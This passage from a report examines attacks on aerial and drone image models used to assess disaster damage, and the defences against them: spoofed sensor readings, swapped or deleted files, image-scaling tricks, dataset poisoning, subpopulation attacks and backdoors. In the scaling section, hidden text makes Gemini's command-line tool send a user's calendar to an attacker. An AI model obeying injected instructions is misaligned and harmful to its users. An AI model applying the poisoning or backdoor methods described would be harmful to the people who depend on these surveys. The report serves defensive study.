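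The fake readings imitated those of a three-axis gyroscope, which measures rotation, and a three-axis accelerometer. The researchers assumed an attacker could observe a drone's real readings and send altered ones to the ground station. They ran the test on recorded flight data. The first detector, trained on both normal flights and flights under attack, classified every test reading correctly when the anomalies were jamming and false satellite signals, which it had seen in training. The second, trained only on normal readings, was right 97.3% of the time.

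When the fakes replaced the readings of a single axis, the detectors missed about 80% of them on average. Forging several axes independently worked less well, because a real drone's movements on different axes are related and the fakes didn't preserve that relationship. In one of the weakest cases, with two accelerometer axes forged, only 5.35% of the fakes got past the second detector. A larger generator that produced the readings together raised this to 22.68%. When the same generator forged the gyroscope, it fooled the first detector every time, even though that detector had a perfect score on familiar attacks.

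The jointly generated readings also varied less over time than real ones, so a check for unnaturally steady instruments might catch them. Forged motion readings could hide from the ground station that someone else was flying the drone, but they wouldn't make a damaged house look sound in the drone's pictures. If the drone signs its readings, an attacker on the radio link can no longer replace them, but malicious software on the drone could still feed false readings to the signing program.

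### Swapped files in the agency's store

Someone with access to the stored images may be able to distort the results using only real photographs. In the flooded county from the earlier example, suppose an insider replaces the photographs of 50 damaged homes in the worst-hit district with pictures of the same homes from before the flood. The model would have flagged about 45 of the original photographs, but it flags only two or three of the replacements, which is its usual rate of false alarms. The district drops from 220 flags to about 178, and its share of the relief money falls from 18.6% to 15.6%.

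The old photographs are genuine, so a signature that covers only the pixels would still be valid. The camera has to sign the time, position and flight number along with the picture, and the agency's software has to compare them with the flight it is processing. Deleting photographs also evades a check of individual files, because the remaining files still match their hashes. A signed list of everything the drone recorded would reveal that photographs are missing.

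The most detailed official advice on protecting stored data is *AI Data Security* (2025), a guidance sheet by the US National Security Agency with two other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend signing the original data and having anyone who later changes the data sign the new version. They also recommend a provenance database, a checkable record of where data came from and what people have done to them. This database should be an append-only log, in which users can add entries but not alter old ones.

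Software can enforce this by building each entry's hash partly from the previous one. With H as the hash function, the third entry's hash is

h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂),

the fourth is built from h₃, and so on. Changing entry 3 changes every later hash, so anyone who has kept a copy of the latest hash can tell that somebody has rewritten the history. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute all the hashes, however. For this reason the agency should regularly send the latest one to a separate system that the administrator can't write to, perhaps at another department. The same goes for the hashes of the images themselves.

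Drone surveys complicate this because ordinary processing also changes files. Stitching photographs into an orthomosaic produces a new image, so the signatures on the photographs don't carry over. The field team that shrank its map of Dekle Beach would have changed the map's hash without any bad intent. NSA and its partners recommend saving each lasting change, such as a resize or a crop, as a new entry that describes it. For an orthomosaic, the entry could list the hashes of the source photographs and the version of the stitching software. An auditor who doubted the map could then stitch the signed photographs again and compare the results.

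The agencies also want developers to verify the database's certificate whenever they start a training run, and to abort the run and audit the database if the check fails. This is sensible and takes little effort. As a rule of thumb, the agencies treat slow changes in a model's performance as probably drift and abrupt ones as probably tampering. This is less convincing, because a hurricane changes the data overnight without any tampering, and the effects of an attacker adding a few altered images each week would look like drift.

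As with the Paris thermometer, a valid signature shows only that nobody has changed a file since signing, not that the scene was genuine. The guidance sheet similarly warns that content credentials, which are signed information attached to a media file about its origin and edits, don't establish that the content is true. The agencies call for a signature when an organisation takes in a dataset, which leaves files unprotected on their way from the aircraft unless the camera or the drone team has already signed them.

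### Images that change when a program shrinks them

Many image models, especially older ones, accept images of only one size, so a program shrinks larger images first. Some shrinking methods ignore most of the pixels. An attacker who alters only the pixels that the program reads can produce an image that looks normal to the person labelling it but different once shrunk.

F-Secure's *Threat modelling geospatial machine learning systems*, based on a study the security company conducted in April 2021, includes an altered image of a car park. At its original size of 2048×1294 pixels, the image shows the car park full. After a program shrinks it to 256×162 pixels, the car park looks half empty. The altered pixels form a grid of grey dots that a careful viewer can just make out on the large version.

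The arithmetic explains why so few changes are enough. Each side of the picture becomes about eight times shorter, so one pixel of the small image stands for a block of 8×8, or 64, pixels in the large one. The simplest method copies one pixel from each block and discards the other 63. An attacker who controls those copied pixels controls the whole small image, although they are only 41,472 of about 2.65 million. Other methods read more of each block:

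| Shrinking method | Pixels read per 64-pixel block | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1.6% |
| Bilinear, without smoothing | 4 | 6.3% |
| Bicubic, without smoothing | 16 | 25% |
| Area averaging | 64 | 100% |

Suppose a dark car has a brightness of 40 and the asphalt 140. If the attacker repaints the one pixel that the nearest-neighbour method reads from a 64-pixel block, the block becomes 140 in the small image and the car disappears there. Area averaging gives the block a brightness of 40 + 100/64, or about 41.6, so the car remains. To remove it, the attacker would have to repaint the whole block, and the person labelling the image would notice.

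The direction of the error depends on whether the model receives the altered image during training or in use. In training, the labeller marks every car in the full car park, but the model receives a half-empty version with the same marks. It learns to treat some bare asphalt as cars and would later tend to count too many. If a trained model analyses the same image, it counts too few, while an analyst who opens the original sees a full car park. F-Secure describes its attacks as theoretical and reports no measurements of lost accuracy.

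The attacker has to know what size the program shrinks images to and what method it uses. F-Secure considers both fairly easy to guess, or to work out by sending test images if the system is open to the public. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits did this with checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges, which different methods distort in different ways. The researchers then hid written instructions in images so that the text appeared only after shrinking. Google's Gemini command-line tool followed such instructions and sent a user's calendar data to an attacker's email address, helped by a default setting that approved actions without asking the user. Stealing calendar data is very different from making a program miscount cars, but hiding content in images this way still worked on commercial products four years after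 F-Secure's study.

A hash would reveal an image altered in the agency's store, but not one that arrived already altered. For that case, F-Secure suggests enlarging the shrunken image and comparing it with the original. One comparison uses colour histograms, which count how many pixels have each colour. This is weak on its own, because moving damage from one house to another could leave the counts the same. F-Secure pairs it with a perceptual hash, a fingerprint that, unlike a cryptographic one, stays similar when two pictures look alike. F-Secure also suggests either area averaging or deleting the pixels that the shrinking method would read and filling them in from their neighbours. Replacing the pixels removes the hidden picture more thoroughly, because averaging still mixes in the altered ones.

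Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images so that they don't need shrinking, and advises against looking for a safe way to shrink them. If images must be shrunk, it recommends showing users what the model will receive. A labelling platform could do this by displaying the shrunken image beside the original. Developers who cut an orthomosaic into full-resolution tiles avoid the problem, provided nothing shrinks the tiles later.

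### Public datasets and volunteer maps

An agency that downloads a dataset also takes on any changes made to it earlier. In the best-known work on this problem, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could get altered images into a dataset. They looked at general collections of web images, not drone surveys.

Many of these datasets were lists of web addresses with a caption for each image, and users had to download the images themselves. If a web domain expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images to everyone who later downloads from the list, while the captions stay the same. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of ten datasets. They knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale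 dataset.

People still cite the $60 figure, but it describes conditions before the researchers warned the maintainers and six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks. Their lists now include a hash of each image, so the downloading software can reject an image that no longer matches. The researchers also supplied a patch that added such checks to the most popular downloading tool. The checks discard some harmless images too, because resizing a picture changes its hash, and they don't catch images altered before they were listed. A collection of aerial photographs that the publisher distributes as one fixed archive has no links to hijack, but the agency should still compare the archive's hash with the published one.

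The same paper describes a second attack that may matter more for public mapping. Wikipedia publishes copies of its content at predictable times. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if someone makes a false edit just before a copy is taken, it stays in that copy permanently. NSA and its partners cite an estimate that attackers could have altered as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

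OpenStreetMap, one source of CLARKE's building outlines, also depends on volunteers to correct bad edits. If someone deleted the houses along a street shortly before an agency downloaded the map, the agency's copy would still lack them after volunteers had restored them online, and CLARKE would skip those houses. This is an inference from the Wikipedia work, not a documented attack on a disaster map. Comparing the new download with one from a month earlier would reveal the missing houses. The joint guidance recommends that those who publish such copies delay release so that reviewers can examine recent edits.

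### Imagery, labels and models from contractors

Commercial imagery is usually handled by fewer parties, and a contract can require signatures. But a signature added on delivery shows only that a file hasn't changed since it left the company's servers, and an employee could have altered the picture the day before. Signatures made in the camera, together with access to the unprocessed frames, would let the buyer check more of the steps between capture and delivery.

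Labels need separate protection because developers often store them in a separate file. Even if every photograph is hashed, someone could still change "destroyed" to "no damage" in that file. If each labeller signs their work, a dishonest one can still enter false labels, but the developers can trace those labels to that person. CLARKE's 130 annotators labelled an average of about 167 buildings each. If one had been dishonest, signed records would have let the developers recheck a few hundred buildings at most instead of all 21,716.

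Developers also commonly start from a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on a large collection of images, and then adjust it with their own images. F-Secure warns that weaknesses in the original model can carry over and are hard to find by inspection. These weaknesses can include a backdoor. A matching hash shows that the agency received the file the publisher released, but not whether that file was already corrupted.

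An attacker can also reach a model through the software around it. Automatic tools download some of the packages used to build a program, and a poorly configured tool may choose a public package over the company's own if the two share a name and the public one has a higher version number. In February 2021, according to F-Secure, security researchers used this weakness to place harmless code inside the systems of at least 35 large technology companies. Malicious code placed the same way could change a count directly or alter the model's training. Companies can prevent this by specifying exact package versions, checking their hashes and keeping approved copies on an internal server.

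For all third-party datasets and models, NSA and its partners advise buyers to strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that the product is free from known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this considerably, because a supplier who has never looked for poisoned images can honestly sign the certificate. The agencies acknowledge that nobody can yet prescribe exact methods for filtering very large datasets, and ideally they would like suppliers to describe their methods and provide test results. Those results would be more useful to a public agency than the certificate, and are easiest to request before the contract is awarded.

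### A false report about a Chinese ship

Combining data from several sources can also produce a dangerous error even without tampering. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

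An analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the material on board, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which recounts CNN's findings. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials examined the report more closely and found the mistake. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

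According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), the account rests on four anonymous sources. The military commands that reporters approached did not comment. One source called the report "entirely false". None of the published accounts mentions deliberately altered data, so as far as anyone has shown, this was an error rather than data poisoning or input manipulation. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that one of CNN's sources knew of similar chatbot errors elsewhere in the intelligence community.

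Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* uses the incident to argue that militaries take on extra risk when they mix their own data with commercial and open-source information. The argument is sound, since an adversary who can't reach a classified database may be able to plant a false document on the open web. But the ship incident is a poor example, because the chatbot apparently drew the wrong conclusion without interference from an adversary.

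Signatures on the manifest and the intercepts wouldn't have prevented the mistake either, because both could have been authentic. A provenance record that continued into the finished report might have prevented it. The standard format made the chatbot's guess look like the intelligence that officers were used to trusting. If the report had stated that a chatbot identified the cargo, and from which documents, the officers would have known what to check before the aircraft took off. The address lists that Florida's emergency managers requested after Hurricane Debby need a similar note of the model and image behind each damage label.

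## Training data that lower accuracy or bias an estimate

Hashes and signatures don't stop people who are allowed to change a training set from adding false data. A model trained on such data may make more mistakes everywhere, or it may make them mostly about one kind of home. The second outcome is harder to notice and more useful to an attacker who wants to influence a decision.

### Four ways to change a training set

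In label flipping, the attacker changes an image's label but not the image itself. If 1 means "damaged" and 0 means "undamaged", flipping changes a label y to 1 − y. With more than two classes, the attacker picks a wrong label, either at random or to suit a purpose. Anyone who opens a flipped example can see the mistake, such as a collapsed roof labeled "undamaged". But reviewers open few examples, and honest mistakes are common. *Data-Centric Benchmark for Label Noise Estimation and Ranking in Remote Sensing* (2026) cites estimates that 8.0% to 38.5% of the labels in real datasets can be wrong.

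An attacker can also add false examples. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) consider this more realistic than changing existing examples, because it doesn't require breaking into the developer's database. A member of the public could add false examples when contributing photographs after a flood.

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists deletion as a form of data poisoning, alongside injection and alteration. If an insider deletes most photographs of damaged mobile homes from the training data, the model has few examples of such damage to learn from, and a reviewer who checks the remaining images finds nothing wrong with them.

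Experiments on ordinary labelling errors give some idea of the effect of missing data. In *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026) damaged the labels of aerial and satellite images in four ways: they shifted the outlines, coarsened them, drew them loosely or left objects out. They adjusted each kind of error until the damaged labels had an average overlap with the correct ones of about 0.70, on a scale from 0 to 1. Missing objects did the most harm on three of nine datasets, including one of building footprints and one of floods. Random shifts did the least harm on all nine. Across the four kinds of error, the models' average score fell from 84.2 to 72.4 on the building dataset and from 51.4 to 45.9 on the flood dataset.

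Leaving a building out of the labels deprives the model of an example and also marks the building's pixels as "not a building", so training pushes the model to ignore similar ones. The researchers were simulating careless labeling. An attacker who left out only one kind of building would concentrate the loss of accuracy on that kind.

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters images slightly but keeps labels that look right. According to *SAGE* (2026), such examples survive inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label. One version, feature collision, exploits the way networks classify. A network first turns an image x into a list of numbers called features, written f(x), and its last layer chooses a label from them. Say the attacker wants the model to classify a particular damaged house, t, as undamaged. They take a photograph, b, of a house that really is undamaged and search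 for an altered version of it. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe the search with a formula equivalent to

x* = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The double bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers. The first term is small when the network's features for the altered picture resemble those of the damaged house. The second is small when the altered picture still looks to a person like the original undamaged house. β sets the balance between the two terms. A reviewer sees an undamaged house labeled "undamaged", but the model learns from the same picture that features like those of the damaged house mean "undamaged".

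Feature collision works best when developers keep a pretrained network fixed and train only its last layer. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues add in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) that the attacker needs full knowledge of the model, and that the effect gradually fades if developers later retrain the whole network on clean images.

Newer methods also work on networks trained from scratch, but their success varies with the target. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tested one method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They altered 1% of the images, or 500, to change the model's answer for a single test picture. The average success rate over 900 combinations of picture and wrong label was 78.94%. The attack succeeded in all eight trials for 58.67% of the combinations, but in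 fewer than 40% of trials for 17.44%. Pictures that were hard for an unpoisoned model to classify were easier to attack. In a damage survey, those would probably be the borderline cases.

Xu and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the training data, the model's design and the exact picture to be misclassified. After a flood, the model has usually finished training before the drone takes that picture, so clean-label attacks on single pictures are a poor fit for disaster surveys. They might suit an attacker who already has the archive photograph that an agency plans to analyse.

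### The attacker's problem as a formula

All four methods fit one formula with two levels, because the attacker acts first and the developer then trains as usual:

choose D′ to maximise E(V, w*), where w* = the w that minimises L(D′, w).

D′ is the training set after the attacker has flipped, added, removed or altered examples. w is the set of all the model's adjustable numbers, and L is the ordinary training loss, such as cross-entropy. In the right-hand part, the developer unknowingly fits the model to D′ and gets the numbers w*. V is the set of cases on which the attacker wants errors, and E measures how badly the trained model does on them. The attacker can make only limited changes. For instance, D′ may differ from the genuine data in at most 1% of examples.

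The choice of V determines the kind of attack. If V contains every home in the county, the attacker wants to lower accuracy overall. If V contains only the homes in one district, the attacker wants to bias the estimates for that district, and would normally also subtract a penalty from E for errors elsewhere, since those errors could reveal the attack. If V contains a single house, the attack targets only that case.

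An attacker can solve the problem exactly for a very simple model, such as one whose only adjustable number is its estimate of repair costs. If the model is trained with squared error as the loss on 99 homes with an average cost of $10,000, its best estimate is that average. Adding one home with a claimed cost of x dollars changes the estimate to 9,900 + x/100 dollars. The attacker therefore claims the largest cost that anyone would believe. A claim of $100,000 raises the estimate to $10,900.

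A large network has no such shortcut. The attacker's examples affect the final errors only through w*, and finding w* means training the network. If one training run takes ten hours, trying 1,000 versions of D′ one after another takes more than a year. The attacker could reduce the number of attempts by using calculus to work out how w* would shift if a poisoned pixel became slightly brighter, but that requires tracing the change back through the training steps, which takes a lot of memory. Goldblum and colleagues describe an early method that had to craft poisoned examples one at a time for this reason. Its inventors applied it only to a single-layer network.

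Training the same network can also produce different models, depending partly on its random starting numbers. An attacker who solved the problem for one training run might therefore have the wrong answer for the developer's run. Practical attacks use approximations instead. Xu and colleagues tested gradient matching, which alters images so that each training step on them pushes the model roughly toward the error the attacker wants.

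### General damage

Random label flipping is the crudest way to lower a model's accuracy. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared it with backdoors on two standard sets of small grey images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). They trained three simple models on 8,000 images from each set and tested them on 2,000 clean ones. For the backdoor, they stamped a white square in the corner of some training images and changed those labels to one chosen class. These are the results, in per cent, at the highest poisoning rate of 20%:

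| Images and model | Accuracy, no poisoning | Accuracy, labels flipped | Accuracy, backdoor | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.05 | 83.00 | 89.80 | 98.84 |
| Digits, linear SVM | 84.00 | 79.05 | 82.85 | 99.56 |
| Digits, random forest | 94.75 | 94.00 | 94.25 | 100 |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 82.95 | 77.95 | 82.00 | 98.67 |
| Clothing, linear SVM | 76.65 | 70.65 | 73.35 | 99.39 |
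| Clothing, random forest | 84.55 | 84.35 | 84.45 | 100 |

Flipping a fifth of the labels lowered the accuracy of the logistic regression and the SVM, which both draw straight boundaries between classes, by 5 to 7 points. It hardly affected the random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees. With ten classes and random flips, 80% of the images of a digit keep the right label and each of the nine wrong labels gets only about 2.2%, so the correct label easily wins a vote. An attacker who poisons a damage survey with two classes has an easier task, because every flipped label on a damaged home adds weight to the same wrong answer.

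The backdoors succeeded at least 96.67% of the time even at a poisoning rate of 5%, while accuracy on clean images at that rate never fell by more than 0.7 points. An ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the flipped labels in the two weaker models but would have missed the backdoor in most cases. The study used tiny images, a single random seed and no neural networks, so its percentages are weak evidence about drone imagery. For the random forest on digits, for instance, the whole effect of the flipped labels was 15 test images. Lu and colleagues found that attacks using only the training data, such as label flipping, often fail against deep networks when the aim is to lower overall accuracy.

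### Bias against one group

Label flipping is much more effective when the attacker concentrates it on a subpopulation, meaning a group of similar cases. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) introduced such attacks in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. For each attack, the paper reports target damage, which is the rise in the error rate within the group, and collateral damage, which is the rise outside it. The paper measures both on new test cases, so an attack counts as a success only if it causes errors on members of the group that the attacker has never seen.

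The researchers trained a network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their attacker sorted a separate 25,000 into 100 groups of similar pictures and added mislabelled pictures from one group to the training set. In the most vulnerable group, 126 false examples, equal to 0.5% of the training set, raised the error rate by about 74 percentage points. Across the five worst-hit groups, the attack raised the error rate by an average of 61.6 points for the targeted group and 1.3 points for other images. Results were similar for a model that guessed people's gender from photographs of their faces, where adding 29 false examples to 7,000 genuine ones raised one group's error rate by 50 points.

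The attack works because a flexible network tends to treat similar images alike. If false labels outnumber true ones within a group of similar images, the easiest way to lower the training loss is to give the whole group the false label. Images outside the group look different, so the model can still classify them correctly. An attacker therefore needs only enough false examples to outnumber the true ones in that group, not in the whole dataset.

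The headline figures come from the most vulnerable of 100 groups, so they apply to an attacker who doesn't care which group suffers. The attacker also knew the network's design. When the researchers used a different network to form the CIFAR-10 groups, target damage in the five worst-hit groups fell from 61.6 to 15.7 points. Groups that a person might want to harm were also harder to attack. Even with two false examples for every genuine one, the five worst-hit groups defined by race and age lost an average of 19.2 points on a smaller version of the face model, compared with 33.5 for groups formed by computer.

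More elaborate attacks were not always better. On the small face model, a method that estimates each example's influence raised the average damage in ten groups from 8.4 to 38.6 points, but took over five hours per attack. That method was too slow to finish on the full network, where a faster approximation did 18.2 points of damage, compared with 23.5 for plain label flipping.

In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 experiments to find out which models and which groups of data are most at risk. They flipped up to two-thirds of a group's labels in most tests, and more in some of the image tests. Larger models generally lost more accuracy. In a model that detects toxic comments, poisoning a group of 314 comments lowered accuracy on that group by 2 points in the smallest version and by 82 in a larger one. The pattern was much weaker for photographs of faces, where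 the largest and smallest models lost the same amount of accuracy when half of a group's labels were false. Accuracy on the smallest groups fell by an average of only 4 points for comments and 9 for photographs, apparently because the models didn't extend the false label to the rest of the group.

Gupta and colleagues report that *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) found no link between a group's size and its vulnerability to poisoning in simple models trained on income data.

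The main obstacle to biasing a drone survey's model against one district is that a photograph of a roof doesn't show which district the home is in. An attacker needs a visible feature that is common in that district and rare elsewhere, such as mobile homes or clay tiles. The model would then also be biased against homes with that feature in other districts. Gupta and colleagues suspect that attacks worked less well on photographs because the model had to infer the group from the picture. A model that received each home's coordinates along with its image would probably be easier to bias against one district.

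### The flooded county after poisoning

In the flooded county from the earlier example, suppose most homes in the worst-hit district are mobile homes, which are rare elsewhere, and someone has poisoned the training data so that the model's recall in that district is 60% instead of 90%. The model finds 120 of the 200 damaged homes there instead of 180. It still wrongly flags 40 undamaged homes, so the district's flags fall from 220 to 160, or 27%. The county total falls from 1,180 to 1,120, or only 5%.

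The attack lowers accuracy only slightly, from 94.6% to 94.0%. Before it, the model correctly flagged 720 damaged homes and correctly left 8,740 undamaged ones unflagged, for a total of 9,460 out of 10,000. Afterwards, it classified 60 fewer homes correctly. Accuracy depends mostly on the undamaged homes, because there are so many of them that a model that flagged no homes would score 92.0%.

The same accuracy can also hide very different outcomes for the district. The last column below shows the targeted attack, and the middle one shows general damage that misses the same number of homes but spreads the misses evenly among all damaged homes in the county:

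| | Before poisoning | 60 extra misses across the county | 60 extra misses in the worst-hit district |
|---|---|---|---|
| County accuracy | 94.6% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| County recall | 90% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| County flags | 1,180 | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| District flags | 220 | 205 | 160 |
| District's share of relief money | 18.6% | 18.3% | 14.3% |

Every county figure is the same in the last two columns, so only a check by district distinguishes the general damage from the targeted attack. The general damage leaves the district's share of the money almost unchanged, while the targeted attack reduces it by nearly a quarter.

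The drop in accuracy would be even harder to see in a realistic test. If the county checks a random 1,000 homes, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about 0.7 points, slightly more than the attack does. The sample would contain about 20 damaged homes from the district, and the model would find 12 of them instead of 18. An official who checked those 20 homes separately would have reason to worry but would not yet have proof. The attacker could also keep the county total at 1,180 by causing 60 false alarms in other districts. Accuracy would then be 93.4%, and the worst-hit district's share of the money would fall to 13.6%.

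### When the test images carry the same change

A poisoned model can score higher than a clean one if the attacker has altered the test images in the same way. Scharf, Trenti and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification*, using 32×32-pixel radar images of eight types of military vehicle. In every image, they set the brightness of one background pixel according to the type of vehicle, with a little random variation so that it blended in.

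The model trained on unaltered images classified 99.05% of clean test images correctly. The model trained on altered images scored 99.3% on test images with the same alteration, but 92.68% on clean ones. It got about 208 of the 2,840 clean images wrong, compared with 27 for the unpoisoned model. When the researchers instead added a faint noise pattern for each vehicle type to the whole background, the model scored 99.86% on altered images and 82.18% on clean ones. Both poisoned models had learned to rely on the background as well as the vehicle.

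Scharf and colleagues altered all the images, so the result applies to a supplier who controls a whole dataset, not to a labeller or volunteer. They wanted to show that their type of model, a tensor network, lets developers see which pixels it relies on, and the altered pixel stood out clearly. They didn't run the same test on a conventional neural network, so the study is not evidence that tensor networks resist poisoning better.

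The same failure can happen by accident. If one drone took most of the photographs of damaged homes and had a smudge on its lens, a model could learn to associate the smudge with damage. Test images set aside from the same flights would also carry the smudge, making the model look more accurate than it is. A buyer can expose both problems by testing the model on images that the supplier of the training data has never handled.

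### Errors that return through retraining

*Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), assumes that developers periodically adjust a model using data from its operation. The new data can dilute earlier poisoned data if people label them independently. But labelling is expensive, so an agency may be tempted to use the model's own output from the last flood as labels for the next version. Damaged homes that the model missed then enter the training set as "undamaged".

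Sending inspectors only to flagged homes doesn't solve this problem, because they would correct the false alarms but wouldn't visit the homes the model missed.

A simplified calculation shows how the error persists. Assume that the agency removes the poisoned examples but trains each new model on labels from the latest flood, and that each new model's recall is 90% of the share of damaged homes with correct labels. If the poisoned model found 60% of the damaged homes in the district, the next one finds 0.9 × 60%, or 54%. The last two columns assume that inspectors also check a random half of all homes, flagged or not, and correct those labels:

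| Model | Never poisoned, no inspections | Poisoned, no inspections | Never poisoned, half inspected | Poisoned, half inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| First retraining | 81% | 54% | 85.5% | 72% |
| Second retraining | 72.9% | 48.6% | 83.5% | 77.4% |
| Third retraining | 65.6% | 43.7% | 82.6% | 79.8% |

Without inspections, recall falls even in a district that nobody has attacked, and after three retrainings the poisoned district still trails it by about 22 points. With inspections, the gap shrinks from 30 points to under 3. Real models could do better than these figures, since a model can sometimes learn the right pattern despite scattered wrong labels, or much worse, if the wrong labels come to outnumber the right ones for a particular kind of home.

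*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes data poisoning from model collapse, the decline of models trained on other models' output, mainly by the presence of an attacker. The poisoned district combines the two. An attacker caused the first error, but the agency's own routine keeps the error going after the attacker has left and the false examples are gone.

Frequent retraining also gives an attacker more chances to act. Zhao and colleagues describe an "accumulative" attack on models that learn from a continuous stream of data. The attacker first feeds in examples that slowly change the model without lowering its accuracy, then adds a final poisoned batch that does far more damage than it could have alone. An agency that compares each new version only with the previous one could miss the slow phase. Comparing each version with the original model on the same new images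 gives a fixed baseline, provided the original was sound.

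## Backdoors in aerial image models

Testing each version of a model on the same images won't reveal a backdoor unless some of those images contain the trigger. An attacker needs access to the training data or the training process to plant the backdoor, and later needs access to the images the agency analyses, or the scene they show, to use it.

### How a model learns a backdoor

In the basic method, which Khan and Abusaqer used on digits and clothing, the attacker marks some training images with a pattern and relabels them. (In clean-label versions the labels stay correct.) The developer then trains the model as usual, and the loss that training lowers is a sum:

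total loss = loss on the clean images + loss on the images with the trigger.

Lowering the first part requires the model to learn what a damaged roof looks like, and lowering the second requires it to classify damaged roofs as undamaged whenever the pattern is present. These requirements don't conflict because only the second group contains the pattern.

A model with three adjustable numbers is enough to show the result. Suppose that training produces this score for a roof:

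score = 4 × damage − 8 × trigger − 2.

Damage and trigger are each 1 if the image shows them and 0 if it doesn't. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into the probability that the roof is damaged. A damaged roof without the trigger scores 2, which gives a probability of 88%. An undamaged roof scores −2, which gives 12%, and a damaged roof with the trigger scores −6, which gives 0.2%.

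The middle term is zero in a test image without the trigger, so changing the 8 to 0 or 800 would not affect any answer in an ordinary test.

A backdoor usually lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat, because the network uses the same weights to classify those images and to respond to the trigger. The drop can be large when the trigger is too faint for the model to detect. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found that with some faint triggers, their models correctly classified only 40% to 60% of objects in clean images, compared with more than 90% for an unpoisoned model. These models couldn't distinguish the poisoned images from the rest, so the wrong labels reduced accuracy much as ordinary label flipping does.

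A test set is unlikely to contain the trigger by luck. If the trigger is an object that stands beside one building in 10,000, the chance that CLARKE's 4,092 test buildings include at least one such building is about 34%. If they did, the developers would see one extra mistake from a model that already makes many.

### One label for a whole picture

A scene classifier gives a single label, such as "harbour" or "golf course", to a whole picture. Brewer, Lin and Runfola published the first backdoor study on satellite images in 2022. According to Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022) in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, the three researchers pasted a white square into some training images, gave those images wrong labels and trained a standard network on the mixture. They used the UC Merced collection of land-use photographs and a set of images for rating roads. The network classified ordinary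 pictures normally but gave the attacker's chosen label when the square was present. A roads department using such a model might see a broken stretch of road rated as good and leave it off the repair list.

Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, repeated this attack and compared it with a less visible one of their own. Both studies are now dated, and the newest network in either is from 2020.

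The wavelet method separates a picture into coarse structure (broad areas of light and colour) and fine detail such as edges. For example, two neighbouring pixels with brightness 100 and 120 have an average of 110, which is the coarse part, and each differs from that average by 10, which is the fine part. If the attacker lowers the average to 105 and leaves the fine part alone, the pixels become 95 and 115, and the edge between them stays as sharp as before. Dräger and colleagues mixed the coarse part of a trigger picture into each poisoned image this way, so roofs and roads kept their outlines.

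They poisoned 30% of the training images and tested four networks on UC Merced and on AID, a larger collection from Google Earth. The ranges below cover all four networks:

| Dataset and trigger | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| UC Merced, white square | 45.1% to 86.3% | 3.9 to 13.9 |
| UC Merced, wavelet | 66.6% to 84.6% | 3.5 to 6.9 |
| AID, white square | 93.6% to 99.6% | 0.3 to 1.9 |
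| AID, wavelet | 93.3% to 96.2% | 0 to 3.1 |

The white square lowered clean accuracy on UC Merced by at least 12 points in three of the four networks, which a careful buyer would notice. Both attacks were much harder to see in the accuracy figures on AID. Dataset size probably explains part of the difference. The attackers moved every poisoned label one place down the list of classes, so the network had to learn a separate wrong answer for each class. With 1,050 training images in 21 classes, there were only about 15 poisoned examples per class in UC Merced, compared with about 50 in AID.

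These success rates are slightly inflated. Dräger and colleagues counted any wrong answer on an altered picture as a success, and unpoisoned networks misclassified 2% to 11% of the clean pictures. They also reported no score for an unpoisoned network on the altered pictures, although mixing in another image could confuse that network too.

The study calls the wavelet trigger invisible but also mentions a slight change in visual style. The review by Xu and colleagues, which shares two authors with the wavelet study, concludes that nobody working on Earth observation had yet produced a trigger that people couldn't perceive. A reviewer would have a fair chance of noticing the change when comparing an original with its altered copy side by side, but could easily attribute the odd colours to haze when looking at the altered copy alone.

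### Boxes around objects

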